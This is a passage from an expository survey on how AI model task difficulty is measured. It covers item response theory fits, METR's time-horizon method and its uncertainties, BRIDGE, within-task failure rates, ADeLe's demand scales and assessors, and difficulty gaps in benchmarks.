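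The shortage of models is hard to fix. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running the same models again reduces the noise in each model's result on each item but does not add more models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of neural network as one of the four tools to analyse 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

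A large number of models can also be misleading, because many of them are closely related. Standard fits treat models as independent, but fifty fine-tuned copies of one model carry much less information than fifty unrelated models. In the MMLU data, models derived from the open model Mistral formed a visible group with its own pattern of answers. Choosing models by ability does not solve this problem, since 7 of the 12 models in Sun and colleagues' sample come from three developers.

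One check is to leave out a whole family of models and predict its members' scores from the rest. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) does this with the one-parameter formula and several alternatives. On a translation benchmark, the formula alone predicted much worse than every other method. But a method that combined the estimated ability with information about how similarly the models behave was the best or close to the best in 14 of 16 settings.

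### Several abilities on one scale

All three formulas give each model a single ability. If one model is better at mathematics and another is better at coding, a single number for each model cannot rank them correctly on both kinds of item. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities and weight them differently for each item. In the usual version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This describes poorly a task that needs both skills, such as a proof that the model must also write as working code.

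Multidimensional versions need results from many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses 192 models and more than 5,000 questions to identify several underlying factors in safety benchmarks. Sun and colleagues tried two and three dimensions on their 15 smaller benchmarks, and 28 of the 30 fits did not meet the usual standard for convergence. This may be partly because the axes of a multidimensional scale can rotate or flip without changing any prediction. Whatever the cause, the failed fits are not evidence that these benchmarks measure only one ability.

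The assumption is easier to test with language models than with people. A person remembers a question, but a model can attempt it many times without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers can measure its success probability on each item directly. *Models* explains how to check whether one ability per model and one difficulty per item can reproduce the order of these probabilities. If they can't, a researcher can remove faulty items, add dimensions or fit each subject separately. Takayama and Shimizu fitted MMLU's subjects separately, but a single ability still suited some subjects much better than others. In high school psychology, the main pattern in the results was almost 13 times as strong as the next one, but in abstract algebra it was only 1.7 times as strong.

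## Can the time a human needs stand for difficulty?

Item response theory ranks tasks by difficulty, but its scale has no natural unit, so a difficulty of 2 means little to someone who has not seen the other items. The time a skilled person needs for a task is much easier to understand, and METR uses it to describe what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced this approach, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

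### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

METR calculates a task's *human time* as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. Attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically has about four attempts. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

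METR then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve, which METR writes as

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the difficulties are measured in advance by timing humans rather than estimated from the models' results. METR chooses the h and β that make each agent's results most likely. Similar tasks each get less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

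The formula also says that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. For an agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 12 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about 3 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method of analysis.

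A time horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task. The people METR times are new to the task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

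### Horizons in November 2026

GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's account of METR's data. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published an update with a new set of tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now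 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold under the original trend of doubling every seven months.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works best when a program can check the answer, which is possible in coding and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction.

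Human time does not capture this difference. If designing a good test and repairing a large program both take a person three days, they have the same difficulty on METR's scale, even though a model may manage only the repair. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The working-week figure is therefore best read as applying to well-specified work with a checkable result.

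### How precise are the estimates?

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The interval is so wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more and none took over 30 hours.

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its results depend on such choices. The selection of tasks mattered most, and often left the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the drop is more likely due to how strongly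 a few tasks can affect the estimate than to the model having trained on them.

The shape of the curve also affects the estimate. With a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task. Real agents occasionally fail such tasks, and fitting the curve to those failures lowers β. This flattens the whole curve and moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks.

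METR showed how strong this effect is by counting every Opus 4.6 run on a task under 15 minutes as a success, regardless of its actual result. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same β for every model.

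Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered them by 10% to 15%.

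Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes tasks seem shorter. METR's geometric mean includes only successful attempts, so a task that three people fail and a fourth finishes in two hours counts as a two-hour task. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

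Doubling times are much more stable, and changed by less than 10% in every version ErnestScribbler tried. If every recorded human time is 30% too long, the formula makes every horizon 30% too long as well, so the doubling time does not change. But an error that grows with task length would change it. For instance, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

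### Is a longer task harder for a model?

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log t with a flexible curve, f(log t), that is the same for all systems and never falls as t increases. In a second version, they also let tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty, as in item response theory.

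The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat section, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI system on average. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases look the same size on METR's chart.

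Both new versions predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, all the methods gave nearly the same curve. Accounting for the flat stretch therefore changes estimates for earlier systems more than those for recent ones. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond the longest tasks in their data, and the working-week horizons of November 2026 are longer than any of those tasks.

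Nguyen and Fithian also scored each system's ability without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of how fast models' ability on these tasks is growing, even where the times on its axis are misleading.

On other kinds of work, the link between human time and difficulty can be much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

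In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, workflows that take people longer were also harder for the agents. The test contains 108 workflows, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

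These success rates are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Opus 4.7 failed more than three-quarters of the workflows that take people under 45 minutes, although METR had put the 50% horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The agents could mostly handle individual clicks and commands, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. A person who uses email and spreadsheets every day may find it easy to avoid these mistakes, and the benchmark's developers note that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

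Strict scoring explains part of the gap. Workflows average about 27 checkpoints, and an agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete the whole workflow only 44% of the time. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of workflows but earned 54.8% of the available points. Even so, a horizon measured on coding tasks does not carry over to office work on a desktop.

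### Predicting human time from model results

Timing people is expensive, and it becomes more so as tasks grow to days or weeks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to avoid it by running the conversion in reverse. They estimate the difficulty b of each task from many models' passes and fails, using the two-parameter formula of item response theory. They then use 170 tasks with human times from METR to fit a straight line:

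log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in log human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. Liu and colleagues can use the line to predict a human time for any task that enough models have attempted, even if nobody has timed a person on it.

The predictions were tested on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges with records of how long the first team took to solve each one. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and double the recorded time. Predictions based on raw success rates were much too short. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times from the task descriptions, they ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but gave times that were too long. The test left out every task that no model had solved, since model results cannot determine how difficult such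 a task is. The method is therefore least useful for the hardest tasks, which are also the most expensive to time people on.

A more basic limitation is that BRIDGE cannot identify tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. If most agents fail an expense claim that takes a person 30 minutes, BRIDGE will predict a human time of many hours. It measures difficulty for models and converts it to human time, and the conversion is right only for tasks that resemble METR's.

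Liu and colleagues find that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months and had reached roughly two hours for the best model in their data. They rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro. According to Cotra, METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5. The two methods agree better on the speed of progress than on the horizon itself. Their agreement on speed is weaker support than it may seem, because Liu and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, takes its time scale from METR's tasks.

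### Do agents have a constant failure rate per minute?

Success falls with task length, possibly because of what happens during a task. In 2025, Toby Ord observed that METR's data fitted a simple rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts how this idea developed and explains why the data cannot show whether it is correct.

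Under Ord's rule, an agent with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so the horizon works like a radioactive half-life. For a horizon of two hours, the rule gives very different predictions from METR's curve with β = 0.6.

| Human time | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 84% |
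| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 6% |
| 24 hours | 18% | 0.02% |

Whether the failure rate is constant matters to anyone who needs high reliability or wants to attempt tasks far beyond the horizon. Later analyses fitted more flexible curves and found that the rate seemed to fall as a task went on. Ord then concluded that it was probably not constant after all.

Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow either. METR's data include each task at only one length, so comparing one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks means comparing different tasks. Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its success rate is then 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 39% on three-hour tasks. Someone who treated these numbers as describing a single task over time would conclude that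 the chance of failure was 42% in the first hour, 23% in the second and 13% in the third. The apparent decline comes entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks.

Zhao proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any METR curve with β of 1 or less. When β is below 1, tasks with rising or falling failure rates can produce exactly the same curve. A β of 1 or less means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as for an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 50% horizon of two hours.

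Running each task more than once helps show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within every task, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. In METR's data, double successes were more common than a constant rate would produce for most of the strongest models, which would suggest that the failure rate rises during a task. In the newer of METR's two data sets, though, the result was no longer clear when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

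This use of repeated runs also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic steps. The model got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The drop was even larger for a second open model. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

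The experiment used two open models and an artificial task, so it does not show how large the effect is in METR's data. It does show that making a task longer can make its early steps harder. Final results alone are usually not enough to distinguish this effect from a failure rate that rises as the agent works. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and include tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

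### What time horizons are useful for

Time horizons are most useful for tracking progress on well-specified, checkable software work. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, far larger than any of the errors in METR's sensitivity analysis. Time horizons are much less useful for ranking two similar models. If their estimated horizons are 10 and 12 hours, a few different tasks or another reasonable curve could easily reverse the order.

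Time horizons can also support forecasts, but the pace of growth may change. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Faisal reports a working week for November, which is about 40 hours.

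A model's time horizon is a poor guide to which jobs AI could take over, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

If a task resembles METR's, a model's horizon can serve as a first guess at whether the model will succeed. The guess is rough because a model often succeeds every time on one task and fails every time on another that takes a human just as long, as the GPT-5 agent did. A few attempts at the task itself, or at close variants, are usually more informative than the time a human needs for it.

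## Can difficulty be judged from the task itself, before a model tries it?

Success rates, fitted difficulties and human times all require someone to attempt the task first. A judgment based on the task's text could be made earlier, while a user is still deciding whether to give the task to a model. The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which researchers at Princeton, Cambridge, Microsoft and elsewhere published in *Nature* in April 2026. It rates a task's demands on 18 scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same scales, defines these demands as what a fully competent solver must satisfy to answer correctly.

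### How ADeLe rates an item

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more skill. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items for each.

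*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* bases the levels on how many people could do the item, which is meant to make levels comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, an item is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who gets it right, and at level 5 if that takes a group of 100,000. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

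GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does the rating. It receives one rubric and one item at a time, reasons step by step, and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. ADeLe's developers used it to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, which took 289,944 ratings. One of the items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man, with these levels:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied science (which includes medicine) |
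| 4 | Natural science |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science (which includes mathematics), volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does and doesn't know |
| 0 | Abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social science |

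According to these ratings, the question needs graduate-level medicine but only middle-school mathematics, a difference that a single difficulty score could not show. A model that gets the question wrong is therefore more likely to lack medical knowledge than to be bad at arithmetic.

### Reading a model's abilities from its success curves

To measure a model's ability on one scale, ADeLe's developers run the model on the rated items and plot its success rate at each level. High demands on other scales could distort the plot, so at each level they keep only the items with no higher rating on any other scale. The medical question therefore counts only towards the applied science curve, at level 5. The developers then fit a logistic curve to these success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 should solve about half of the items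 at level 4.

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this procedure kept 3,785 items for natural science and gave an ability score of 4.3. The model's average accuracy on those items was 62%. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would lower that average to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the ability score. Unlike estimates from item response theory, the ability score also doesn't depend on how other models performed.

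It does depend on the choice of items in other ways, because few items are demanding on only one scale. Abilities above 5, which some models have, are also uncertain because no items are rated that high. These values depend heavily on an artificial point that the developers add at level 20, where they assume zero success. That point accounts for half of the weight in the fit.

Once a model has an ability score on every scale, its scores can be compared with an item's demands. In the developers' example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low. The model's other three abilities are higher than the item requires, but they don't make up for the shortfall.

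*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* applies the same reasoning to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical item in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solves 90.5% of the set. It solves 13.3% of the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and sometimes 5. Seen separately, the two scores might lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

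### Harder without being more demanding

Suppose a test puts ten simple additions into one item and gives credit only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 60% of the time. The item is harder than a single sum, but it needs no more skill at arithmetic. ADeLe records this added difficulty on its volume scale, which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

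Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. A model may solve a familiar item from memory, which would make its reasoning look better than it is. A third measure, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. A program calculates it from the number of options, so it is 75% for a question with four options. The developers use it in addition to the 18 demand scales when they predict success.

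Volume is close to METR's measure of human time, except that a language model estimates the time from the text. The ADeLe Team notes this similarity and argues that a single dimension has limited power to explain or predict results. The evidence supports this, as predictions based on all 19 numbers did better than predictions based only on atypicality, volume and unguessability. The AUROC was 0.84 compared with 0.74 on familiar tasks, and 0.75 compared with 0.64 on new benchmarks.

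### Predicting success on a new item

These predictions come from an *assessor*, a small program that estimates the probability that a particular model will succeed on a particular item. ADeLe trains a separate assessor for each model on that model's past successes and failures. Each assessor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and its inputs are the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability.

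The developers compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One is also a random forest, but it takes *embeddings* as input, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The developers tested all three on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on benchmarks left out entirely. The table shows averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

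| Test items | Measure | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 3.7 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked items no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, although they gave more accurate probabilities. Their main advantage was on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did no better than guessing. But the embeddings are an old type that gives each word a fixed meaning, and the Llama model has only 8 billion parameters, so a predictor built on a stronger model might do better than either.

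Predictions on new benchmarks were also much better for some models than for others, with an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model tested. The developers think one reason is a shortage of items hard enough to make the best models fail. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The closest figure in the *Nature* paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, but AUROC measures ranking, not the share of predictions that are right.

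A simple formula can also compare abilities with demands, without any training. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* applies the logistic function to ability minus demand on each scale, then averages the results. In the earlier example with four abilities, ignoring guessing, the values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. With an ordinary average, the formula gives 0.67 and would wrongly predict that the model will probably succeed. A geometric mean gives more weight to the low value, but is still 0.52. The best version of the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of about 11 percentage points, so the trained assessor is much better for estimating probabilities.

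Six of the 19 numbers are enough for a useful prediction. They gave an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The scale for knowing what one does and doesn't know was the most informative. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales, leaving out atypicality and volume, to choose small subsets of benchmarks that take less compute to run.

### Other ways to judge difficulty in advance

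The alternative that takes the least computing is to ask a language model for a single rating. In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. Predictions based on this rating had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for demand levels. On both new tasks and new benchmarks, the rating's AUROC was about 0.70, while demand levels reached 0.81 and 0.75 respectively. On new benchmarks, the single rating was about as useful as the fine-tuned Llama, which took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it assessed.

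People can also label difficulty, either by recording how many test-takers got an item right or by asking experts to rate it. Test-taker results are real evidence of difficulty, but people have to attempt every item. Expert ratings are also slow. The people who rated items for ADeLe usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that rate, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all the ratings that GPT-4o did.

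Pairwise judgments don't need a rubric. A language model judges which of two items is harder, and a statistical model turns many such judgments into a scale. In the usual version, the probability that the judge picks item i as harder than item j is σ(bᵢ − bⱼ), where b is an item's perceived difficulty. Comparing every pair of ADeLe's items would take about 130 million judgments, so a researcher would compare only a sample. The result is a single, relative scale, which can show that one item seems harder than another, but not why, or whether a given model can do either.

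Another approach is to train a small classifier on a model's *hidden representations*, the numbers it computes as it reads a question, to predict whether the model will succeed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly added an extra output to a language model and trained that output to estimate, before the model answered, its chance of being correct. This can pick up information about the particular model that a rating of the text would miss. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, and it doesn't explain what makes an item hard. It may also transfer poorly to new kinds of tasks. The AUROC of the fine-tuned Llama, which learned from its own internal representations rather than those of the model it was assessing, fell from 0.84 to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

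The difficulty of some tasks can be calculated by counting the steps in a known procedure. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, and two six-digit numbers take 36. Counting steps is precise and lets test designers create items of any difficulty. But a model with a calculator needs only one step for either problem, and nobody can say how many steps it takes to interpret an airline's fare rules. ADeLe's developers considered setting their difficulty levels by generating items with more and more reasoning steps, but decided against it because the resulting scales would be too narrow and impossible to compare with one another.

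### Do people and models find the same tasks hard?

Tasks that are harder for people are generally also harder for models, but a model can still fail at tasks people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found this pattern across several families of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Even the larger models, with more training to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions on which they reliably avoided mistakes.

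ADeLe's later results show a similar pattern across more kinds of demand. Among items whose highest rating was on a given scale, success fell as the level rose for 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the developers had few demanding items. Individual items do not always follow this pattern. GPT-4o correctly answered a question about serving legal papers on a university, although both people and GPT-4o had rated the question at level 5 for social science. It got a geometry problem wrong that both had rated at level 3.

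People are also poor at predicting where models will fail. The supplement to the *Nature* paper cites a test by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. It also cites Vafa and colleagues, who found that people who have seen a model do well tend to overestimate how well it will do next, particularly with larger models and when the stakes are high. So a person may correctly judge that a task is hard for people and still be wrong about whether a model can do it.

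### Blind spots and human categories

If a language model doesn't understand why a question is difficult, it may rate the question as easy and then get it wrong. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. They then discussed large disagreements and settled on a consensus. On an index where 0.7 is usually considered good, agreement averaged 0.83 between the people before discussion and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. This agreement shows that GPT-4o and people who know the project well can apply the rubrics consistently, but not that either is right. GPT-4o also made some clear mistakes, such as giving a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science when the people gave it a 0.

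The developers also tested whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from the consensus. The correlation averaged −0.06 but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across the 18 scales. With 50 items per scale, chance would produce about one correlation beyond ±0.28, and there were five. Some of these were positive and others negative, so they don't show one consistent bias, but the overall result is only weak evidence that GPT-4o has no blind spots.

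With ratings from DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74, almost the same as with GPT-4o's ratings. The method is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, but the two models could still share blind spots, for example because they learned from similar text.

Another objection is that the scales reflect human ideas about ability. They draw on research into human and animal psychology as well as AI, and the developers acknowledge that every such list depends on culture. Models can also fail for reasons that none of the scales describe. Two wordings of the same question may get identical ratings, for example, but a model may answer only one correctly. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters less than testing how well they predict real results. This is a good defence of using the scales to forecast performance, but a weaker one of the claim that they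 identify the causes of failure, since different sets of scales could predict about equally well.

Tying the levels to the number of people who could solve an item also becomes a problem as models improve. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the first version in March 2025, and there are very few good rated items at level 5 or above. The developers have proposed a second rubric to divide these items into levels from 5 to 10+. But under the original rule, a level 10 item would take a group of 10 billion people to solve, more than live on Earth.

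## How do benchmarks use difficulty scales, and what do gaps in difficulty hide?

A benchmark's score depends on how difficult its items are, as well as on the model. Sun and colleagues place difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and write s(z) for a model's success probability on items of difficulty z. If a benchmark has n items with difficulties z₁ to zₙ, the model's expected score is

score = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n

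A benchmark score is the model's probability of success at each difficulty, averaged over the difficulties of the chosen items. A declined item counts as a failure here, though some scoring rules give credit for declining.

The choice of test items can determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose model P solves 60% of items at every difficulty, while model Q's success rate falls linearly from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 1. On a test of four items with difficulties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, Q's expected score is 62.5%, which is higher than P's 60%. But if every difficulty from 0 to 1 had equal weight, Q would average only 50%, 10 points below P.

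### Mismatch and gaps

Sun and colleagues use two measures to find such problems. *Mismatch* is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution, usually an even spread. Four evenly spread items would have difficulties of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The items in the example are 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.025 away from these positions, so the mismatch is 0.1375. The *largest gap* is the longest stretch of the scale with no items. In the example, it runs from 0.3 to 0.9, a length of 0.6.

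Sun and colleagues prove that one model's lead over another on the benchmark differs from its lead under the target by at most L times the mismatch, where L is the most that the difference between the two models' success rates can change per unit of difficulty. In the example L is 1, so the limit is 13.75 percentage points. P goes from a 10-point lead under the target to a 2.5-point deficit on the test, a change of 12.5 points. A model that leads by more than the limit under the target must also lead on the benchmark. In practice L is usually unknown, so a high mismatch is a reason to check the mix of items, but it doesn't show how to correct the score.

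A gap in difficulty between test items can hide progress. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 20% to 80%, but only on items with difficulties between 0.35 and 0.85. Its score on the four-item test stays the same because the test has no items in that range. Sun and colleagues prove that if the range of improvement is no wider than the largest gap, no statistical test can guarantee to detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, however many times the model attempts each item. If the range is wider than the largest gap, enough attempts will almost certainly reveal the improvement.

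This guarantee covers the worst case, which may be rare. Under the one-parameter formula that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, a gain in ability raises the success rate at every difficulty, so some of the gain would show up on items on either side of the gap. A gap is therefore more likely to make an improvement look small than to hide it completely.

### What 25 benchmarks look like

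Sun and colleagues calculated both measures for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. Ten differed from an even spread by at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval, the programming benchmark Chen and colleagues used to test Codex, had both problems.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
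| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (mathematics contest) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Large gaps in difficulty occur mostly in small benchmarks. Among 30 difficulties picked at random, the largest gap would average about 0.14, and the largest gaps in the study's three AIME contests are 0.12 to 0.18. But HumanEval's largest gap is nearly five times as large as expected by chance for 164 items.

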